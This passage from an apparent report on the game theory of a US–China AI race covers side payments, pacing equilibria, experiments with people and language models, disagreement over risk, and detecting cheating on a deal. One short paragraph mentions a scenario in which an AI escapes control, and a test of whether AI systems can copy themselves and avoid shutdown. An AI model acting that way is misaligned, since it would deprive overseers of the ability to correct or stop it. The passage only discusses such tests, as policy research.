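Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to show that such a trade can work. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a treaty that would make their inferior status permanent. US intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a weapon within a decade. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after negotiators added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

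Help with technology was only one reason countries gave up nuclear weapons, since many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The historian Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager dispute, denies that the treaty exchanged help for restraint. Swango argues that the United States had made no commitment to help the countries that gave up weapons, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty.

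Giving countries civilian nuclear help in return for restraint may also have encouraged some of them to seek weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found countries receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. These correlations don't establish that the help caused countries to seek weapons, because countries that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for reactors. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good.

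Shared AI would probably carry more of this risk than shared reactors. A reactor is a different machine from a bomb, but in the AI model the leader hands over advances toward transformative AI itself, so if the deal collapses, the race resumes with the laggard further along. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. When they are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, which counts against helping it. In a very hostile race, the shared danger can fall if a laggard that is already close behind catches up.

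### Trading AI restraint for something else

Issue linkage means compensating a party for restraint with a concession in another area, such as lower tariffs. It is attractive because it can move value from one side to the other without changing the odds of the AI race. In the worked example, the laggard could make its transfer of 19.2 by granting market access.

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer China, but they would change the odds of winning. If a regime initially keeps the odds at 80/20, the leader would prefer it to a race until its own chance of winning fell to 73%. Shifting the odds by about two points, to 78/22, would produce the Nash split without any payment. No government could measure the effect of a chip shipment that precisely, and a large enough mistake would leave the leader worse off than in a race.

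The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, show how linking safety to other issues can hinder discussion of it. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. Singer wants Washington to refuse any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, as it did then. Chinese developers have since begun to test for extreme risks themselves, and Singer thinks narrow talks about testing could succeed because both sides now have their own reasons to want them.

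An offer of chips may also be worth less to China than it once was. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that export controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China should not depend on another power in any sector critical to national security. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, complains that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations.

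One reply is to make the incentive conditional and easy to withdraw. Friedman suggests conditional relief from export controls as part of a gradual agreement with reversible concessions. Chips suit this approach fairly well because the recipient needs a continuing supply. But if a buyer doubts that the supply will last, it will keep building its own chip industry.

### Promises that come due after one side has won

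Most of AI's benefits will arrive after the race, so a leader gives up least by compensating a laggard with a promised share of them. Suppose that the laggard in the worked example stops altogether, and the leader, now certain to win, promises to hand over enough afterwards to produce the Nash split. The laggard gets 32.1 if the leader keeps its word and 17.1 if it doesn't. Racing is worth 28.8 to the laggard, so it has to be at least 78% sure that the leader will keep its word. Even if the leader offered its entire gain over racing, the laggard would need to be 64% sure.

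A dominant winner would have little reason to pay, and this applies to companies too. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

The usual answer is to compensate the other party early and in instalments. The technology deal does this, since the laggard receives each discovery while it can still go back to racing. Unlike a single transfer at signing, instalments also give the recipient something to lose if it cheats. Companies can transfer a claim on their profits in advance, as shares. OpenAI's chief executive has proposed giving the US government about 5% of the company, according to press reports cited in Morin (2026). Shares still have value only to the extent that courts can enforce the holder's rights.

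Sharing benefits early is risky because the benefits that are hardest to take back tend to be the ones that most help a rival race. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. A leader can cut off access to its models or stop sending profits at any time. Resources such as computing power stay with the recipient, which makes them a more credible inducement, but a rival can also use them to race.

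### Why power is harder to share than money

Astral Codex Ten argues that advanced AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. That could well be true of money and medicine, but security depends on what the other side has. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the US economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years. China would be about a thousand times richer but might still be defenceless. *AI 2040* would deal with this by confining AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. But *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan barely describes how governments would decide which uses of computing power to allow, and whoever makes those decisions holds much of the power.

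*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) proposes that the two countries share the power directly. A model is software that anyone can copy at no cost, so the leading country could let its rival catch up immediately by sharing its model. A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. The paper therefore proposes merging leading American and Chinese companies into a single laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model. Each would also get roughly half the computing power used to run the models, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

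A joint laboratory removes the need to trust a winner's promises, provided that no secret national project overtakes it. It is also very close to the equal split that the leader in the worked example refused. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Friedman finds the same problem in *AI 2040*, where the terms that would attract Beijing would also make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

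Goldstein and Salib answer that the leader is less safe than it thinks, because a rival that is falling behind may attack. In the worked example, the leader would accept an equal split without payment if the risk of catastrophe from racing, including war, exceeded about 39%. At lower risks, somebody would have to compensate it.

### Paying people to race

An actor already gains in bargaining by strengthening its outside option before talks begin, and it gains more if this also weakens the other side's. If the laggard in the worked example could raise its chance of winning from 20% to 30% before talks began, its outside option would rise by 6.4 and the leader's would fall by the same amount, so the Nash split would give the laggard 6.4 more. The laggard would therefore gain from spending anything less than that on catching up, and the leader would have just as much reason to spend on staying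 ahead. In the technology model, too, distant states have a reason to get closer, because a leader may pay only a laggard that is close enough to frighten it.

Negotiators could reduce this incentive by basing payments on each side's capability at a date before the talks started. They could also pay every country that stays out of the race, including those that pose no threat, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian technology to all its members. Paying every country costs more, and it does nothing to prevent a race before anyone proposes a treaty.

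Even a perfectly enforceable promise to pay can do harm. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The best outcome overall is for the first driver to swerve and get 1 while the second drives straight and gets 2. But the first driver makes a binding promise beforehand to pay the second 20 if this happens. If the second drives straight, swerving would now leave the first worse off than crashing, so the second knows the first will not swerve, and swerves instead. The first driver gets 2 and never has to pay, while the second gets nothing. An AI company could in principle do the same by promising to pay a rival a ruinous sum if the company ever slowed down alone.

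The economists Jackson and Wilkie proved a more general result, which *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) summarises. When players can bind themselves to make payments, an efficient outcome that was stable before may stop being stable, because each player designs its promises to benefit itself. This can happen even if everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* suggests letting the players vote on the whole package of promises, which any one of them could veto. Alternatively, they could commit in small stages, with a limit on each promise and unanimous consent before the next stage.

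## How large the shared danger must be compared with the prize

Rivals need threats or payments only when the shared danger is too small to hold them back by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out how large the danger has to be for two competing firms.

### A race between capability and safety

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

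Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of e^(αA − βB), which rise with its own capability at the rate α and fall with its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Pacing means both move at speed g and stay exactly level with safety.

The risk usually climbs during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, which is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing worth the same amount. What happens depends on where the effective hazard falls:

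- Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that two firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer the race. The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but escapes the hazard for as long as its lead lasts, so it gains only if the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α.

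Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each unit of current profit is worth the following in the long run:

- if both pace, 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- if both race, 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

If one unit of time is ten years, racing raises a firm's profits by about 20% a year, the rival's racing lowers them by about 10%, and the discount rate is 30%. Pacing can last once the effective hazard is above 5% a year, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 10%. At a hazard of 9%, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profits and racing is worth 3.4.

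The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it grows with β, the harm each firm's progress does to the other. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the upper cutoff stays at 1.0 and the lower one drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Firms that mostly take customers from each other gain little by racing together, so a smaller danger is enough to make pacing possible, though their race is just as hard to stop once it has started.

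All these cutoffs assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. A chief executive who expects to die in the disaster should therefore accept pacing at a hazard below these cutoffs.

### Why both may race when both prefer pacing

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a race between them can go on indefinitely. If they are level and one slows down, the other still pushes capability past safety, so the danger stays the same and the slower firm falls behind. The shared loss drops out of Tan's model for the same reason.

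A firm with a small lead has a better chance of ending the race. Say it is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival, which is one year of progress at full speed if a unit is ten years. If it slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. What the leader gets depends on what the rival does next:

| The leader's choice | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| It keeps racing | 0.345 |
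| It slows down, and both pace once they are level | 0.370 |
| It slows down, and both race once they are level | 0.340 |

By these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will join it. This threshold is low because the leader risks only a small lead and can start racing again. But once the leader is more than about 0.29 ahead, or nearly three years, it does better to carry on than to let its rival catch up, even if it is certain that the rival would then pace. In the model's version of pacing, the firm behind always races until it is level, so the leader gives up its whole lead for safety. The leader would lose less under a regime that let it stay ahead.

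Firms can also enforce pacing with a grim trigger, the threat to race permanently after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing. Under that limit on the hazard, any regime that meets the participation condition is therefore also self-enforcing. The result requires each firm to see immediately when the other speeds up, and pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models.

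The threat also requires that a firm can start again after slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can only stop for good. Here safety does not advance, the hazard rises with capability, and the danger ends when development does. With α = 2 and β = 1, both firms would like to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β = 1. Neither does, because a firm that carried on alone would still gain, and a rival that had stopped for good could not punish it. They stop only when the hazard reaches α = 2. These are the cutoffs of the other model with g set to 0. So a pause that firms can end may be easier to agree on than a permanent halt, because each firm can threaten to resume development if the other does.

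*Racing to Ruin* also examines firms that would like to stop immediately if their rival did. Each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, and it learns of a stop only after a delay. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, an immediate stop and an endless race are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Some company heads describe their situation in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Saying this in public commits neither company to a pause, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either would do.

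### Faster safety work and more patient firms

Faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive because firms have to hold back less. Suppose g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, where risk grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety. The gap then widens more slowly when firms race, so the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.45. But the upper cutoff falls further, from 1.0 to 0.4. The hazard is now above the cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though it is safer than before.

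Patience helps because the worst risks come late in a race. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 2, firms give more weight to those later risks, and the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12. That is above the upper cutoff, so again only pacing survives. If the risk were the same at any distance above safety, patience would not affect the cutoffs.

Safety work cannot guarantee restraint, however. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed, if the risk is small enough. Restraint also depends on how far behind safety already is. In the example, two level firms will pause to let safety catch up if they are less than about 0.65 ahead of it. Beyond that, they prefer to race because the wait would be too long and too risky. This is an argument for slowing down early.

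Safety work in the model also advances by itself, whereas real companies decide how much of it to do. A company that put more people on safety could change the cutoffs for both itself and its rival, but it alone would pay for the extra work.

### What people do in such a race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment to test whether people respond to danger as game theory predicts. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished the study. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

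A safe move earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe move earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. A player who is always safe against one who is always unsafe expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points, while two players who are always unsafe expect 68 each before any setback. When both are unsafe, a player gains by switching to safe play only if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 5.4/68, or about 92%. Mutual safety is an equilibrium from about 51.5%, so between those two risks mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria, as in the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

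Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, played unsafe somewhat more often, but the increase was much smaller than the theory implies. Their evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that almost everyone will play unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost no one will at 90%. A version with much more random behaviour fits the results better.

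The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* claims more than the data support. After rounds in which both players were safe, those who were ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was the opposite, with players who were ahead more likely to stay unsafe.

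The evidence that players copied their opponents is stronger, though it also depends on the method. In one analysis, when a player's own last move was safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, which accounted for lasting differences between pairs, it raised those odds by only about a third (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

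The prize was worth £2, so the experiment cannot show how a government would behave if its survival were at stake. Companies and states also have advisers, can negotiate, and take far longer over their decisions. The experiment can test whether a higher risk is enough to produce restraint when the incentives are clear. The conditions favoured restraint, because only the winner suffered the setback and so had more reason to be careful than someone who shares the damage with a rival. Yet people facing a 90% risk still played unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that growing danger may not stop a race by itself.

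### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares some of these models with people and with the evolutionary model's predictions.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
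| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano matched the human average but with a different pattern of play. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of strategies. Pham and colleagues also tested two models with a third, fourth and fifth company added, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily in either.

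Instructions had a much larger effect than risk. When the prompt described a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state in only 37% of cases and the expected payoff in 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. Larger models may do better, but the results cannot replace evidence about companies or governments. They suggest that an organisation using such a model for strategic advice could get very different recommendations depending on how it phrased the question.

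### When the sides disagree about the danger

The analysis so far assumes that both players know the risk, but developers of advanced AI have to estimate it. Rendall and colleagues expect even developers trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, and think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

In the invented race from the first section, the regime cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Now suppose that one of the two equal rivals thinks the risk is a tenth as large, so that the regime cuts it only from 2% to 0.5%:

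| | Worried rival | Sceptical rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing | 0.80 × 60 = 48 | 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 |
| Value of the regime at a safety cost of 10% | 0.95 × 0.90 × 60 = 51.3 | 0.995 × 0.90 × 60 = 53.7 |
| Highest acceptable safety cost | 15.8% | 1.5% |

If q is the risk from racing and k is the risk under the regime, the highest acceptable safety cost is (q − k)/(1 − k). When the risks are small, this is roughly q − k, the amount by which the regime reduces the risk. If the regime needs everyone's consent, its safety cost can be no higher than the least worried member will accept, which is 1.5% here.

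The worried rival could offer the sceptic a side payment, but at a safety cost of 10% the rival gains only 3.3 from the regime, which is less than the 5.1 the sceptic loses. A payment could satisfy both only if the safety cost were below about 8.5%.

The sceptic would give up more if it thought a catastrophe would be worse than losing the prize. In this example a catastrophe is worth 0, the same as getting nothing. If it were instead worth minus ten average prizes, the sceptic would give up as much as 16.6% to reduce the risk from 2% to 0.5%. So two actors who agree about the odds can still disagree about the regime, if one thinks mainly about lost revenue and the other about human extinction.

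Much smaller disagreements can prevent pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose one firm estimates the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, which correspond to 9% and 4% a year. The second firm values racing at 1/2.4, or 0.417, and pacing at 0.400, so it races. The first firm wants to avoid a race, but it races too because it gains nothing by slowing down alone.

The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines cases in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. The actor with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and that estimate may be favourable only because it is wrong. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of them would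 do so. A careful developer can correct for this by asking why nobody else has gone ahead, but in a race it may conclude that its rivals are just slower.

### What evidence could bring beliefs together

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot continue to disagree once each knows the other's estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse* points out that real people often start with different beliefs, and that it is hard to be sure someone has given an honest estimate. An AI company may play down a risk because admitting to a high one invites regulation.

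Debate has not resolved the disagreement about how large the risk is. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If a catastrophe is valued at 0, the sceptics would give up at most 0.12% of AI's value for a regime that removed the risk entirely. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports that structured debate changed such beliefs little. Results in other fields are mixed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent changed their beliefs, by their own account, while 24% did not and most of the rest said it was complicated.

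Past accuracy does not identify the better judges either. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and forecasters with proven records answered questions about long-term risks to humanity. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to check because new measurements can test them within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in spring 2026 when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) said 2028. But people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it would escape control.

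Evidence helps most when it bears on the step in the argument where two people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces disputes over AI risk mainly to different beliefs about causes, and much less to different moral values. This is encouraging because tests can settle some questions about causes. One of its cases contrasts the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers the arguments for existential risk untestable and contradictory, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a specific way an AI could escape. An experiment testing whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers and avoid shutdown would bear directly on Yudkowsky's scenario, but it would persuade Andreessen only if he accepted beforehand that the test was fair.

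Two people can give different probabilities because they handle ignorance differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one face and unknown markings on three others. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every face that could have a star says 4/6. Neither has made a mistake, and they would agree if they could see all the faces. CSET suggests giving decision-makers both numbers instead of a single probability.

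A limited AI disaster might also change minds. Experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. But an accident caused by careless use would be little evidence of whether a more capable system would resist its makers. And if the accident persuaded one side more than the other, it would widen their disagreement.

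Rivals who disagree about the danger may still both prefer a safety regime if they can agree on a test for the danger. Suppose the sceptic in the worked example thinks there is a 10% chance that the worried rival is right that the risk is 20%, and a 90% chance that there is no risk. This gives the sceptic's overall risk estimates of 2% when racing and 0.5% under the regime. A regime that costs 10% of AI's value from the start is worth 53.7 to the sceptic, compared with 58.8 for racing. If the limits apply only when a reliable test shows that the danger is real, the sceptic expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 51.3, or about 59.1, and prefers the regime to racing. The worried rival, who is sure that the test will find the danger, still expects 51.3 under the regime, compared with 48 from racing.

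So both would sign, each expecting a different result. They would have to choose the test before either knew how it would turn out, and the test would have to reveal the danger while there was still time to stop.

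## Whether cheating can be detected soon enough

Two rivals may agree about the danger and still not trust each other to keep a deal. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which quotes the interview, calls this problem the assurance dilemma.

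### How likely detection has to be

In the invented race in the first section, each side gets 51.3 if both keep to the regime and 48 from an open race. A side that races in secret while the other complies gets 78.2. Suppose the honest side discovers the cheating with probability p and immediately starts racing too, which puts both back in the open race. The cheat then expects

48p + 78.2(1 − p).

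Cheating stops paying when this falls to 51.3, so the probability of detection has to be at least

p = (78.2 − 51.3)/(78.2 − 48) = 26.9/30.2, or about 89%.

Inspectors who found four cheats out of five would not be good enough. The figure is so high because the regime is only 3.3 better than an open race, so going back to racing is a mild punishment. If the cheat also pays a penalty of 20, perhaps through sanctions, discovery leaves it with 28. The required probability is then

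p = 26.9/(78.2 − 28) = 26.9/50.2, or about 54%.

The threat to resume the race also makes smaller penalties effective. If an authority discovers half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 53.8 when the victim keeps complying, but 23.6 is enough when the victim goes back to racing.

Penalties can deter honest sides from joining if inspectors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest side with probability q, after which the race resumes and that side loses the 20. The regime is then worth 51.3(1 − q) + 28q to that side. Once q exceeds about 14%, this is less than the 48 it would get by never signing. Without the penalty, an honest side would join however often inspectors raised false alarms, since the worst outcome would be the race it would have faced anyway.

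All this assumes that the honest side detects cheating before it has lost any ground. If the cheat's advantage builds up evenly over the race, a cheat who goes undetected for a fraction f of the race ends up with 48 + 30.2f. Even certain detection then deters cheating only if it comes within the first 11% of the race, or about six and a half months into a five-year race. With the penalty of 20, detection can come as late as 77% of the way through, or just under four years in, and still deter cheating.

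### How soon it has to come

AI companies use models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines how this affects pacing. Each firm can see its rival's models only on release, a fixed time L after the rival has built them, so L is the detection lag. A model also starts to earn profits and create danger only on release.

If both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race, its faster models come out after a time L. The rival starts racing when it sees them, but its own faster models take another L to come out. Until then, the cheat competes against products that are still improving slowly, and afterwards it keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of progress while pacing, as a fraction of racing speed.

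Take the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) and a constant hazard of 0.9. For each unit of current profit, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term is what the cheat gains before the rival's faster models appear, and the second is what it gains in the race that follows. With no lag, the formula gives 1/2.9, or 0.345, which is the value of an open race. If the lag is so long that the rival never responds, it gives 1/2.4, or 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.400, and cheating is worth the same when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, so the longest lag at which pacing can last, L*, is about 0.61.

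One unit of time is how long a firm racing at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh do not convert this to years. If a unit is ten years, as in the earlier example, L* is about six years, but a slightly smaller hazard makes it much shorter:

| Hazard per unit of time | L* | L* in years, if a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
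| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 |

The detection lag matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5, both firms prefer an open race to pacing, so even instant detection would not deter them. At 1.0 and above, the danger itself deters cheating. At a hazard of 1.0, a firm that raced forever against a rival that never responded would get 1/2.5, or 0.400, which is no better than pacing.

The tolerable lag for AI is probably shorter than six years. In the model, an unreleased system sits unused until its release date, but a real company can use it to build the next one, so the cheat's lead would grow faster than (1 − g)L. If Abecassis is right that automated AI research could run away within weeks, almost any lag would be too long. A state that feared for its survival would also have more to lose during the lag than the firms in the model, which lose profits by falling behind.

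### What else inspectors learn

A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. Their explanation is that access thorough enough to reveal cheating also reveals information that helps an attacker.

Their model has a state that might arm and a rival that can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. Any deal has to meet two requirements, which they call transparency and security. For transparency, the state must expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. If the rival relies on spying alone, and leaving out discounting, the condition is

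[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from keeping the deal rather than having it collapse. G is the gain from having the new weapons rather than being in a collapsed deal, and k is the cost of trying to arm. The rival can offer up to S as a reward for complying. It withdraws the reward if it detects an attempt or if the attempt succeeds, since in the model everyone can see finished weapons.

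With invented values of 10% for λ, 100 for G and 2 for k, the temptation to cheat is 8. Spies then have to detect a third of the attempts if S is 20, and 78% if S is 10. Where spies cannot detect that many, the state has to admit inspectors.

The security requirement then matters, because the rival must not be able to profit from what its inspectors learn. AI companies would worry about theft in particular, because someone with full access to a model could copy it, a risk that doesn't arise when arms inspectors count missiles.

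The invented race shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose spying alone finds 20% of cheats, a side could get 40 by using what it learned to steal or sabotage the other's systems, and each further 10 percentage points of detection takes more access and adds 2 to that 40. With the penalty of 20, the regime needs 54% detection. Theft and sabotage are then worth about 47, less than the 51.3 from the regime, so the deal is safe. Without the penalty, the regime needs 89% detection. Theft and sabotage are then worth about 54, so the deal fails. Penalties and intrusive inspections are therefore partial substitutes. But if each 10 points added 4, theft and sabotage would be worth as much as the regime at 48% detection. That is below the rate the regime needs with or without the penalty, so no level of inspection would work.

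Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to exploit them in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.
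- Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would reveal little else.

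Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear weapons field, put more weight on politics. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) argues that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international. Coe and Vaynman, however, argue that arms control is so contentious at home because each side refuses the intrusive checks that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

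The disagreement matters for AI, where much of the current work aims to build tools that show whether a party is complying and reveal nothing else. If Coe and Vaynman are right, such tools would remove the main obstacle. Panda also considers the tools necessary, but warns that even the best may fail without diplomats and institutions to turn them into a lasting agreement.

### When it helps to know how strong a rival is

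Inspections may also reveal who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing this makes a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery, Park and Trager (2022 draft, published in a journal in 2024), traces that finding to an extreme assumption in Armstrong's model, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

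Emery and colleagues model a race between two players in which luck also affects who wins. The race is more decisive when a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more. Revealing both players' capabilities has two opposite effects. Players who learn that they are far apart compete less, while players who learn that they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the second effect is larger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than each player knowing only its own capability. As decisiveness falls, the first effect becomes the larger one, and public knowledge becomes safer.

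They illustrate the danger of ignorance with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government put speed first, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. But they also note that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so better information would not necessarily have slowed it down. Panda also thinks verification can keep governments from planning for the worst case, the kind of planning that fear of a Soviet first strike shaped in the United States throughout the Cold War.

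The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety work matters more, because losers tend to be weaker players who take less care over safety, and because each player is tempted to leave the safety work to the other. Inspectors who visited only the leading laboratories would miss this part of the danger.

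Under a safety regime, inspectors could report whether each side has followed the rules without revealing how capable its models are. That would suit the United States and China if they are close in capability and a small lead is decisive. If luck or copying matters more than a small lead, they would have less reason to keep their capabilities secret from each other.

### What outsiders can check about AI

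A large group of researchers led from Oxford asked in 2025 which AI agreements countries could verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, gave separate answers for that time and for after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
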